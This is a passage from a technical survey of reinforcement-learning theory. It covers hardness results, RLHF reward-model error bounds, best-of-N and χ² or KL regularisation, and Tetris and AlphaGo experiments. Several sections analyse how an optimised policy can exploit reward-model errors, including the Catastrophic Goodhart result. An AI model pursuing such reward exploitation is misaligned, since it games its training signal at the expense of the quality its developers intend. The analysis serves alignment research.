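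The small non-zero predictions for wrong actions are errors in Du and colleagues' tree, but Weisz and colleagues design the features and rewards so that such predictions are correct. There are exponentially many actions, and the same secret action is best wherever a choice still matters. Taking it gives an immediate reward, after which no more reward is possible. A wrong action gives no reward until the last step, where it has a tiny chance of giving a reward of 1.

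The advantage of the secret action is at least 1/4 at the first step but shrinks exponentially toward the last. A planner can therefore either guess the action from an exponentially large set or try to learn from rewards that almost never appear. The total reward in these problems never exceeds 1. With about 10,000 features and 100 steps, the proof implies that any planner guaranteed to lose no more than 0.07 needs an average of about 10¹⁷ queries on some problem in the family.

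Only the rewards at the last step are random. In a fully deterministic system with exact features, Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy had shown in 2013 that a learner need choose badly at most d times over any number of episodes. Several other assumptions also make the number of queries polynomial:

- The features exactly represent the values of all policies, not just the best one.
- The rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features.
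- The best action is better than the next best by a margin that is not too small. In the hard example, this margin is exponentially small at the last step.

Short tasks are also easier. Weisz and colleagues give a method whose query count grows roughly as d^(H+1), which is polynomial in d for a fixed number of steps H.

### Exact values and a fixed dataset

Many systems learn only from logged data and cannot try new actions. In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that good coverage and a class of functions containing the right value function would not be enough in this setting. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* with an example in which the learner chooses between only two candidate functions.

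At the start, a safe action leads to a known reward and a risky action leads to a random "live" room. There are also decoy rooms, which no policy can reach. From a live room, the system moves either to X, which pays 1 at every step, or to Y, which pays nothing. From a decoy, it moves to Z or Y. The learner doesn't know which rooms are live or which of the following two worlds it is in. The values are for γ = 0.99:

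| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are live | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a live room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the safe action | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Value of the risky action | 24.5 | 49.0 |

The data sample all rooms evenly. In both worlds, 1/8 of these samples lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y, so the overall frequencies can't be used to tell the worlds apart. The reward in Z would distinguish them, but the data never include it. A room that has led to X must be live, so a second sample from it would be informative, but repeat samples are rare when there are many rooms.

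Foster and colleagues prove that with S states, any method needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples to avoid a substantial loss. For 10¹⁷⁰ states, their proof rules out success with fewer than about 2 × 10⁵⁵ samples. Coverage is good by the usual measure, since no policy makes any state–action pair more than 16 times as likely as it is in the data. The difficulty comes from what they call over-coverage, in which the data mix relevant states with irrelevant ones and the learner can't tell them apart.

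A learner that could act would solve the problem easily. Trying the risky action 50 times and counting how often it leads to X would identify the world correctly about 97 per cent of the time. For learning from fixed data alone, known results offer these ways out:

- **A class closed under the Bellman operator.** Applying the operator to any candidate must give another candidate, a condition similar to the one in Fan and colleagues' theorem on neural fitted Q-iteration. In the example, this would require a separate function for every possible set of live rooms, and there are exponentially many.
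- **Coverage of every single transition.** This is the stricter condition that Xie and Jiang use. It fails in the example because decoys lead to Z, which the data don't cover.
- **Deterministic transitions.** Good coverage and a class containing the optimal value function are then enough.

A second theorem by Foster and colleagues covers data that real policies collected, which cannot include unreachable states. Up to constants and logarithms, the required number of samples is at least the smallest of S^(1/3), 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)), where C is the coverage ratio. This restriction is much weaker when coverage is good, since the second term is only 4 at C = 64. At C = 640, that term is about a million.

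### What the examples imply in practice

Each of these theorems shows that no guarantee can cover every problem that satisfies its assumptions. The proof requires only one family of hard problems, which may look nothing like Go or conversation. In the tree, a walk with 48 correct turns out of 49 earns the same reward as a walk with none, whereas many real tasks reward partial success. Developers also rarely start from scratch. A language model trained on human text already gives sensible responses a far higher probability than random search would.

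Features from a trained network are not random vectors either, so the useless features in the tree are a poor model of them. However, the positive results require features informative enough to limit the worst-case error, and a low average error on test data doesn't show that the features meet this requirement.

The required accuracy is also very high. Suppose a reward model's last layer supplies 4,000 features and the true reward lies between 0 and 1. Lattimore and colleagues' method would guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 only if some linear combination of the features matched the true reward to within about 0.0006 on every possible response. Human raters often disagree about which of two responses is better, so their comparisons could hardly establish this accuracy even for the responses they see.

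The results on fixed data imply that, in practice, more logged data of the same kind may not resolve an ambiguity that a few dozen new trials would. When developers can run a new policy and measure its true reward directly, the number of trials they need depends on the precision they want, not on the number of possible states.

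## From the error of a reward model to the loss of the policy

When developers optimise a policy against a reward model, the policy's loss depends on how much error the model still has after n comparisons and on how strongly that error affects the policy. Most of the theory treats a whole response as a single action, so there is no bootstrapping and no factor of 1/(1 − γ), and coverage is the main multiplier of the error.

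### What comparisons can identify

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons determine the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt. This constant does not affect choices between responses to the same prompt. Comparisons also give no direct information about responses that never appear in the data, so *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) identifies the reward only for responses that the base policy (the model before optimisation) can produce.

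Very small and very large reward gaps are both hard to measure. With a gap of 0.1 points, the better response wins 52.5 per cent of the time, so it takes about 3,000 comparisons of that pair to tell the gap from a tie. With a gap of 10 points, the worse response wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons. A smaller dataset will probably contain no such win, so a gap of 20 points would fit it just as well.

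Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the estimation error when the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In a language model, these could be the outputs of the last hidden layer. The maximum likelihood estimate consists of the weights that make the raters' choices most probable, which are the weights that ordinary reward-model training looks for. With probability at least 1 − δ,

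RMS error of the score differences ≤ (constant/κ) × √((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

The left-hand side is an average over the pairs the raters compared. κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the model allows, where p is the better response's chance of winning. 1/κ is about 22 for gaps of up to 3 points and about 22,000 for gaps of up to 10 points. With 4,000 features, a million comparisons and gaps of up to 3 points, the bound is about 1.4 points times the unspecified constant. Halving the bound requires four times as many comparisons.

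### When the most likely reward picks a bad response

This bound covers pairs like those in the data, but an optimised policy may favour other responses. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the danger with four responses to one prompt. The true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| X | 1 | 0 | −1 |
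| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Raters compare X with Y once and W with X in all the other comparisons. Nobody rates Z, the best response. Even so, the comparisons of W and X accurately measure the weight of feature 2, which is also the difference in reward between Z and Y.

The weight of feature 1 depends on the single comparison of X and Y. X is worse by 1 point but has a 27 per cent chance of winning. If it does, maximum likelihood makes that weight positive, so the greedy policy picks W or X and loses at least 1 point. The proof shows that the average loss exceeds 0.1 for n above 500. More comparisons of W and X do not reduce this loss, because they contain no information about feature 1.

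A pessimistic estimate avoids this failure. It starts with a set of weights that contains the true weights with high probability, and scores each policy using the least favourable weights in the set. If the set contains the true weights, W and X score no more than their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, whichever way the single comparison went. Y always scores 0, so the pessimistic policy picks Y or Z and loses at most 0.1. Once n is large enough, Z scores above 0 and the policy picks it.

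In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is of order Λ√(d/n), where Λ measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses. In the example, Λ is close to 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order for all problems with the same Λ.

The analysis also covers rankings of several responses. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of 9 responses gave 36 comparisons. The estimate converges with or without splitting, but with large samples, fitting whole rankings gives a more accurate estimate from the same data.

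Nobody can compute the set of plausible weights exactly for a neural network, so developers need a substitute. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a penalty for moving away from the base policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead builds pessimism into the reward model. The model is trained to fit the comparisons while giving the optimised policy as small an advantage over the base policy as possible. The resulting bound depends on the covering number of the reward class, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to a given accuracy. This number can be enormous for large networks.

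### A computable bound for general reward classes

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the covering number by bounding the error in the weights directly. For nonlinear rewards, the new bound falls to zero as the number of comparisons n grows, while Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a term that remains however large n is. A second version of the new bound replaces the unknown true weights with the learned ones, so a developer can compute it given limits on how sharply the network's output responds to its weights.

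Both versions assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true reward exactly. They also require α, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the network's gradients, to be positive. This means that every small change to the weights must alter the predicted score difference for at least one pair in the data. Chen and colleagues state that the bound guarantees nothing if α = 0. This always happens when there are more weights than comparisons, because some change to the weights then leaves every score difference the same to first order. The theorem therefore does not cover a reward model with a billion weights trained on a million comparisons.

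Their experiment used a network with only 84 weights and a simulated running robot whose true reward was known. After training on 100 comparisons, the network ranked 73.4 per cent of pairs correctly. Adding 50 random comparisons raised this to 77.4 per cent, while adding 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96.4 per cent.

### From average error to the error of an optimised policy

Suppose now that the reward model is finished and that, for a given prompt, its error on response y is e(y). Let ε be the RMS error over responses from the base policy π₀. We want to know the average error over responses from another policy π:

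average of |e| under π = average of (π/π₀) × |e| under π₀ ≤ √C × ε

The equality reweights each response by π/π₀, the ratio of how often π produces it to how often π₀ does. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of its factors' root mean squares. The coverage coefficient C is the average of (π/π₀)² under π₀, which equals the average of π/π₀ under π. It is 1 if the two policies are identical.

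The bound can be exact. Suppose the reward model is off by 0.1 on a group of responses that make up 1 per cent of the base policy's output, and is otherwise correct. Then ε is 0.01. A policy that writes only responses from this group, in their original proportions, has C = 100 and an average error of 0.1, which equals the bound of √100 × 0.01.

The bound on the average error leads to a bound on regret. Let π̂ be the optimised policy and π* a better policy to compare it with. If π̂ scores at least as high as π* on the reward model, its regret is at most

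(√C* + √Ĉ) × ε

where C* and Ĉ are the two policies' coverage coefficients. The reward model may underrate π* by up to the first term and overrate π̂ by up to the second. C* is moderate if the base policy already writes good responses reasonably often. Nothing in the reward model's scores limits Ĉ, however. A policy that always gives one particular response, to which the base policy assigns a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, has Ĉ = 10⁵⁰.

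### A limit for every method, and best-of-N

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study methods that leave the base model unchanged. Given a prompt, such a method draws responses from the base model and uses their scores and probabilities to choose one to return. They prove that no such method can guarantee a regret below ¼√C × ε, however much computation it uses. This result holds when C, the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, is at least 16.

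An example with ε = 0.01 and C = 100 shows why more computation does not help. Two groups of responses each make up 1 per cent of the base policy's output. The true reward is 0.1 for one group and 0 for everything else, but the reward model scores every response 0. Any method must choose without knowing which group is better, so in one of the two possible cases it picks the better group at most half the time, and its regret is at least 0.05. Drawing more responses does not help identify the better group, because they all get the same score.

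Best-of-N draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a response only if that response is among the N draws, so it returns any given response with at most N times the probability that the base policy gives it. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the average error of the response it returns is at most √N × ε.

A small N keeps this error low but may miss the good responses. Among the comparison policy's responses, at most a fraction C/N can be more than N times as likely as under the base policy, since otherwise the average ratio would exceed C. These responses may be too rare to appear in N draws, while the draws can roughly reproduce the rest. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues obtain a regret of order

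C/N + √N × ε

The following table shows both terms for ε = 0.01 and C = 100:

| N | C/N | √N × ε | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.03 | 10.03 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 464 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

These figures leave out constants and a logarithm (about 4.6 here). The theorem also requires N to be at least a constant times C times this logarithm, which probably excludes the first two rows. The table therefore illustrates the trade-off and does not predict actual losses.

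The sum is lowest when the two terms are roughly equal, at N = (C/ε)^(2/3), where each is C^(1/3) × ε^(2/3). For fixed C, making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate reduces this regret only 100-fold, whereas it would reduce the general lower limit 1,000-fold. Huang and colleagues show that for every N, there is a problem with a small C on which best-of-N has a regret of at least order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms, so the slower rate is not an artefact of the proof. It arises because a larger N both widens the search for good responses and increases exposure to the reward model's errors.

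Best-of-N does better if no response is more than C∞ times as likely under the comparison policy as under the base policy. The first term then becomes exp(−N/C∞), which falls much faster than C/N. With C∞ = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 460 draws give a sum of 0.22. The regret is again proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. But C∞ can be exponentially large even when the average ratio C is small.

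### Penalising the coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues also give a method that reaches the general lower limit up to a constant. It approximates the policy that maximises

average score − β × (C(π) − 1)/2

where C(π) is the policy's coverage coefficient and β sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction (C(π) − 1)/2 is their version of the χ² divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The penalty acts directly on the quantity that multiplies ε in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound.

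The argument for the exact maximiser π̂ is short:

1. Its regret relative to π* is at most √C* × ε + √Ĉ × ε plus the amount by which π* beats π̂ on the reward model.
2. Since π̂ maximises the penalised score, π* can beat it on the reward model by at most β(C* − Ĉ)/2.
3. For any β, √Ĉ × ε is at most βĈ/2 + ε²/(2β). Adding the terms cancels Ĉ, however large it is.
4. The regret is therefore at most √C* × ε + βC*/2 + ε²/(2β). Setting β = ε/√C* makes this 2√C* × ε.

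In the running example, β is 0.001 and the limit is 0.2, compared with a lower limit of 0.025 for every method.

The maximiser multiplies the base probability of each response by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if this is negative, where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The program estimates λ from N draws. It then goes through further draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

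This takes on the order of √C/ε draws, or about 1,000 in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-N needs about 464 for its weaker guarantee. Once N is large enough for a given β, more draws cannot push the regret above the bound, so a developer can tune β separately from the computing budget. But the ideal β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem from each base model and repeatedly drew samples from these. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model. It covers the smallest and the largest of the four reward models they tested, OpenAssistant's and ArmoRM:

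| Base model | Best-of-8,192, OpenAssistant | χ² method, OpenAssistant | Best-of-8,192, ArmoRM | χ² method, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy at smaller N but made every base model less accurate at N = 8,192. The χ² method prevented this decline. With ArmoRM, best-of-N did slightly better than the χ² method in three cases and much better with Mistral, so caution lowers performance when the reward model is good.

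The comparison also favours the χ² method, because the researchers tuned β but kept N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well, which their theory can explain. On these problems an answer is either right or wrong, so the natural comparison policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. C and C∞ are then equal, and best-of-N has its stronger guarantee.

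### Why a KL penalty can fail

Most developers penalise KL divergence rather than χ² divergence. KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) under π, while C is the average of π/π₀ under π. Because the logarithm grows slowly, a policy can have a small KL divergence and a very large C.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show when a reward model's error matters. They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

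As an example, suppose that the error of a base-policy response exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy writes responses with errors above t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. This raises the average learned reward by more than 10 points. The last column shows the KL divergence of the same change if errors above t had probability e⁻ᵗ, which is a light tail:

| t | Share of such responses | KL divergence | C | KL divergence with a light tail |
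|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the KL penalty vanishes as t grows, but the reward gain remains. In the second row, the policy behaves like the base policy 99.999 per cent of the time, so true quality hardly changes unless the rare responses are exceptionally good or bad. A χ² penalty would rule out this policy, because C grows with t. With light tails, the KL penalty also works, since it stays near 10.

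Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. They extend the result to language models that write one token at a time. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the base policy. If instead the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

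Selecting responses whose score exceeds a threshold has a similar weakness. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, nearly all the scores above it are due to error, and the average quality of the selected responses returns to that of the base policy.

These theorems show that there are bad policies with a high reward and a small KL divergence, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of Starling 7B, an open reward model. It scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. The results for random token sequences were less clear.

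They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 points of reward, far too little to justify the divergence. However, sampling provides little evidence about events too rare to appear in the sample, and light-tailed scores do not strictly imply light-tailed errors. The independence assumption also seems to fail in practice. Bounding the reward keeps the effect from being unlimited, but even then, according to Huang and colleagues, KL-regularised policies can fail to achieve the √C × ε rate for every choice of β.

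### Theorems for the whole pipeline

Three papers from 2026 go beyond a single prompt or a finished reward model. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss of a policy trained on n prompts with a KL penalty. The bound falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of features.

The theorem assumes that the reward is exactly linear in known features. It also assumes that as n grows, the features seen in training come to cover those of every possible prompt and response, with a remainder of order 1/n. Most importantly, the policy trains on true rewards, so the theorem leaves out the error of a learned reward model.

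Li and colleagues extend the result to gradient methods, but in their analysis, matching the 1/√n rate takes n² steps of full gradient ascent or n⁴ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. For n = 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ or 10¹⁶ steps. Their simulations, with 24 and 32 features, agreed with the predicted rates.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* shows that, under certain conditions, total regret stays bounded however long learning continues if new comparisons arrive as the policy changes. The proof shows that a policy's regret is either zero or above some fixed minimum, so regret cannot build up from endless small mistakes.

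Coverage is always finite in this setting. If rewards lie between −B and B and the KL penalty has strength 1/η, no response is more than e^(2ηB) times as likely under the policy as under the base policy. This bound can still be very large, about 485 million for B = 1 and η = 10.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow any form of reward model. They divide the gap between a policy's measured and true performance into three parts:

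- **Sampling error** comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses. For a fixed policy, 10,000 prompts with 4 responses each, a KL penalty of strength 0.05 and log ratios clipped at 10, it is at most 0.044 with 95 per cent confidence. More responses per prompt reduce only part of it.
- **Reward shift** is the reward model's error on the new policy's responses. The bound is the Cauchy–Schwarz one, extended to changes in the mix of prompts.
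- **Clipping error** arises because developers often cap the log ratio ln(π/π₀) of each response to reduce noise. More data do not remove this error. In the second row of the heavy-tail example, a cap of 10 would cut the already tiny KL penalty to about a third.

The reward-shift multiplier is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for responses. Suppose mathematics questions make up 10 per cent of the prompts in the comparison data but half of the prompts in use, and the mix of prompts within mathematics and within the other subjects stays the same. The prompt factor is then about 1.7. If the policy's coverage coefficient is at most 100 for every prompt, the response factor is 10, and an RMS error of 0.01 on the comparison data can become an average error of up to 0.17 in use.

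This calculation assumes that coverage is finite, so the new policy cannot produce anything that has zero probability in the data. It also requires the RMS error relative to the true reward, which Tang and colleagues point out usually cannot be determined from preference labels.

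## Experiments with games too large to enumerate

Tetris and Go have too many positions to evaluate exactly, but a computer can play either game to the end and record the true result. Researchers can therefore measure how well a policy plays without knowing the true value function.

### Tetris as a decision problem

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall onto a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. In the version that most researchers use, the program receives the board and the current piece but not the next one, chooses a rotation and a column, and drops the piece. Each full row disappears and earns one point, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Each of the 200 cells is either full or empty, which gives 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, arrangements. Some sequences of pieces end the game no matter how they are placed, so every game ends eventually and scores stay finite without discounting.

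With γ = 1, the usual bounds divide by zero. Scherrer derived a replacement based on game length. Suppose every policy has at most probability α of surviving the next n pieces, and let L = n/(1 − α). The bound on the loss is then the average error multiplied by a factor of at least L² − L. L is at least the average number of pieces in a game under the best policy. The best program described below clears 51 million lines per game, at 2.5 pieces per line, so L is above 127 million and the factor is above 10¹⁶. No policy can average more than about L/2.5 lines, so even an average error of one line gives a bound far larger than any possible loss.

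### Scores that rose and then fell

Bertsekas and Ioffe (1996), in *Temporal Differences-Based Policy Iteration and Applications in Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, described a board with 21 features:

- the height of each of the 10 columns
- the 9 differences in height between neighbouring columns
- the height of the tallest column
- the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a full cell somewhere above them

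With a constant, this gives 22 weights for 2²⁰⁰ boards. The method, λ-policy iteration, lies between value iteration (λ = 0) and policy iteration (λ = 1). In each round, the current greedy policy plays about 100 games. For every board in those games, the method adds a weighted sum of the later one-step prediction errors to the old estimate. It then refits the weights to these updated estimates by least squares.

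The initial weights cleared a few tens of lines per game. Within 15 rounds, the best policies averaged 2,909 lines for λ = 0, 3,183 for λ = 0.6 and 1,054 for λ = 0.9. With λ = 1, the method made no satisfactory progress, which Bertsekas and Ioffe attribute to noise in the scores. The standard deviation of Tetris scores is about equal to their mean, so telling apart two boards whose values differ by 1 per cent would take roughly 80,000 games from each.

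They also tried ordinary TD(λ) updates, which typically made no substantial progress despite their convergence guarantee. Penalising increases in the height of the pile over the next 10 to 100 pieces worked slightly better than using the real objective. This penalty is much less noisy than the final score, and the best resulting policy cleared 3,554 lines. The limit on the number of pieces was essential because, over a whole game, a good policy survives long enough to accumulate many height increases and would look worse than one that loses quickly.

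In every successful variant, performance gradually fell well below its peak as training continued. Bertsekas and Ioffe called this "intriguing" and had no explanation for it. The weights of the best policies looked no different from those of later policies.

Scherrer found a possible explanation for the fall in scores that is simpler than policy oscillation. He repeated the experiment ten times and got stable curves that levelled off at about 4,000 lines. The original board had 19 usable rows instead of 20, which can account for the difference in level. He then reproduced the fall by changing how the program treated the end of the game. A finished game has a value of exactly zero, because no more points are possible. When the program used the learned estimate for the final board instead, the weights diverged and the scores rose and fell much as they had in 1996.

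A game of 3,000 lines contains about 7,500 boards, only one of which is final. Without discounting, the final board's known value of zero fixes the level of all the other estimates. An error in a tiny share of the data can therefore ruin the whole value function, as in the three-state world where the critic had hardly ever seen state C.

Small samples cause a different instability. Thiery and Scherrer (2010), in *Least-Squares λ Policy Iteration*, trained on only 1,000 transitions, starting from a policy that cleared about 250 lines. With λ = 1, one version of their method alternated between 0 and about 600 lines. The best setting, λ = 0.9 in a version that minimised the Bellman residual, settled at about 800 lines.

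### Searching for weights directly

István Szita and András Lőrincz took a different approach in 2006. They kept a weighted sum of features for scoring placements but stopped asking it to predict anything. Their cross-entropy method searches for weights that lead to high scores:

1. Draw 100 weight vectors from a normal distribution.
2. Play one game with each.
3. Keep the 10 vectors with the highest scores.
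4. Set the distribution's mean and variance to those of the 10 vectors, add some extra variance, and repeat.

The resulting policy cleared about 350,000 lines, nearly 90 times as many as Scherrer's. Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, report that it used the same 21 features. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, list a different set, but Thiery and Scherrer came close to the result when they repeated the experiment with the 21 features. Much better weights therefore existed for the features that the earlier programs used, but fitting values did not find them, and those programs cleared only a few thousand lines.

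Direct search can also miss them. Thiery and Scherrer's ten runs stalled at between 100 and 3,000 lines without the extra variance in step 4. All ten reached between 100,000 and 200,000 lines when a constant amount of variance was added.

### How weights that predict badly can play well

Until then, the best program had used weights that a person chose by trial and error. Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player, scored each placement as

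−4 × holes − wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

Wells are narrow gaps, and deeper ones count more. Transitions are changes between full and empty cells along a row or column. The eroded cells value is the number of rows the piece completes times the number of its own cells that disappear with them. A player using this formula clears about 5.2 million lines on the simplified game.

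The formula is a very poor estimate of value. Its score can never exceed 16, because a piece has four cells and can complete at most four rows, while the true value of an empty board under this policy is about 5.2 million. But the policy uses the formula only to rank the placements of one piece, and multiplying all the weights by a million would not change any move. A least-squares fit must also match the level of the true values, and it may rank two similar boards wrongly if that improves the fit to the large differences between safe boards and nearly lost ones.

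Many rankings do not depend on the exact weights. Algorta and Şimşek describe experiments on dominance. One placement dominates another if it is better on at least one feature and worse on none, so it ranks higher under any weights with the right signs. A piece has a median of 17 possible placements, and removing the dominated ones leaves a median of 3. A stronger form of dominance, which also uses the features' order of importance, leaves a median of 1.

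Tetris scores differ by a factor of 90, even though most choices are easy, because a score measures how rarely a policy gets into fatal trouble. A policy that clears 4,000 lines survives for about 10,000 pieces, and one that clears 350,000 survives for about 875,000. The two could agree on nearly every placement and still differ this much because of a few choices on difficult boards. The average error over ordinary boards is weak evidence of how well a policy makes those choices.

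### Fitting the choice instead of the value

Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer (2013), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, conjectured that good policies in this game are easier to represent than their value functions. They tested an algorithm that learns both but chooses moves with the policy:

1. Take a large sample of boards from games played by a strong existing program.
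2. On each board, try every placement, continue with the current policy for a few pieces, and add a learned value estimate for the board reached.
3. Choose policy weights that minimise the average gap between the best estimated result and the result of the placement the policy selects.
4. Refit the value estimate by least squares and repeat.

The loss in step 3 is zero whenever the policy picks the best placement, even if its scores predict the future badly. Unlike the cross-entropy method, the algorithm can evaluate a candidate policy without playing new games. It reached an average of 21 million lines over 100 runs with 256 million simulated moves, while the cross-entropy method reached 20 million with 1.7 billion.

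The table compares the main results on the full board. The extended features add a few measures, such as the number of rows with holes, to Dellacherie's six.

| Method | Source | Features | Lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ-policy iteration | Bertsekas and Ioffe | 21 simple features | 3,183 |
| λ-policy iteration, repeated | Scherrer | 21 simple features | about 4,000 |
| Cross-entropy | Szita and Lőrincz | 21 simple features | 350,000 |
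| Weights set by hand | Dellacherie | his own 6 | 5.2 million |
| Cross-entropy | Thiery and Scherrer | Dellacherie's 6 | 17 million |
| Cross-entropy | Thiery and Scherrer | extended | 35 million |
| Policy and value together, best policy found | Gabillon and colleagues | extended | 51 million |

Small differences between these scores mean little. An average over 100 games has a margin of error of about 20 per cent, and minor rule changes can have a large effect. Thiery and Scherrer's best program falls from about 35 million lines to 910,000 when the board loses four rows.

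Gabillon and colleagues also ran λ-policy iteration on the full board, where it cleared 2,500 lines at best. It used 620,000 simulated moves per round, against 16 million for their own algorithm, so the comparison is not quite fair. Their tests on a 10-row board are more informative. With the 21 simple features, λ-policy iteration cleared 350 lines and cross-entropy 500. With the extended features, λ-policy iteration reached only 400, while cross-entropy reached 3,000 and the new algorithm 4,300. Better features thus helped far more in choosing moves than in predicting values.

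Value estimates can still be useful. Removing the learned value from step 2 lowered the score on the small board from 4,300 to 3,400. A NeurIPS reviewer also objected that other methods might find a good value function even though policy iteration failed, and pointed to moderately encouraging results from a form of approximate linear programming.

A strong program keeps its pile low, so its games contain few tall piles. Gabillon and colleagues found that sampling training boards of different heights more evenly also improved the results significantly, as one would expect from the coverage coefficients in the average-error bounds.

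### The error of AlphaGo's value network

Go needs a richer approximator than a sum of a few features. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European champion 5–0. AlphaGo combines a policy network, which suggests moves, with a value network, which predicts the winner from a board position. Training the value network minimises the mean squared difference between its prediction and the result, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

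The obvious training data were complete games between people on an online server. The network fitted these well but did much worse on new positions:

| Training data | Error in training | Error on test positions |
|---|---|---|
| All positions from human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The human data set had about 30 million positions, but at roughly 150 moves per game, they came from only about 200,000 games. The network could memorise the results of these games instead of learning to judge positions. Silver and colleagues therefore had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each, which nearly closed the gap between training and test error. A similar problem arises in training a language model's critic, because all the tokens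 in a response usually share one final score.

The test error may be lower partly because self-play games are easier to predict than human ones, and not only because these repeats were removed. The error of 0.234 also does not measure the distance to the true value function. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of winning would have some error, because games that continue from the same position can have different winners. The network also learned to predict the results of AlphaGo's own policy, which can differ from the results of perfect play.

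### How tree search corrects the network

AlphaGo does not simply choose the move with the highest predicted value. It builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations, each of which works as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, repeatedly follow the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves the policy network favours and shrinks as the search revisits them.
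2. On reaching a position at the edge of the tree, evaluate it with the value network and by quickly playing one game to the end. Average the two results.
3. Add this evaluation to the running average of every move on the path.

After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move that the search visited most often.

Suppose the network gives a move too high a value, +0.8, because it misses a strong reply. Once the search finds that reply, later simulations keep following it because the search picks the best moves for both players. If the next nine evaluations are all −0.6, the average for the original move falls to −0.46 and the search turns to other moves. As with the lookahead bounds, the decision depends mainly on positions further ahead, where the result is often clearer.

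The quick games provide a check from outside the network because, although their moves are weak, the rules determine the winner exactly. In tests by Silver and colleagues, the version that weighted the network and quick games equally won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions with other settings, including those that used only one of the two. Running on a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A program can therefore play extremely well using a value network with a substantial average error when search corrects many of the network's mistakes.

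Search can correct an error only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately. If the network makes the same error throughout a branch of the tree, averaging its evaluations does not remove the error.

### Adversaries that beat KataGo

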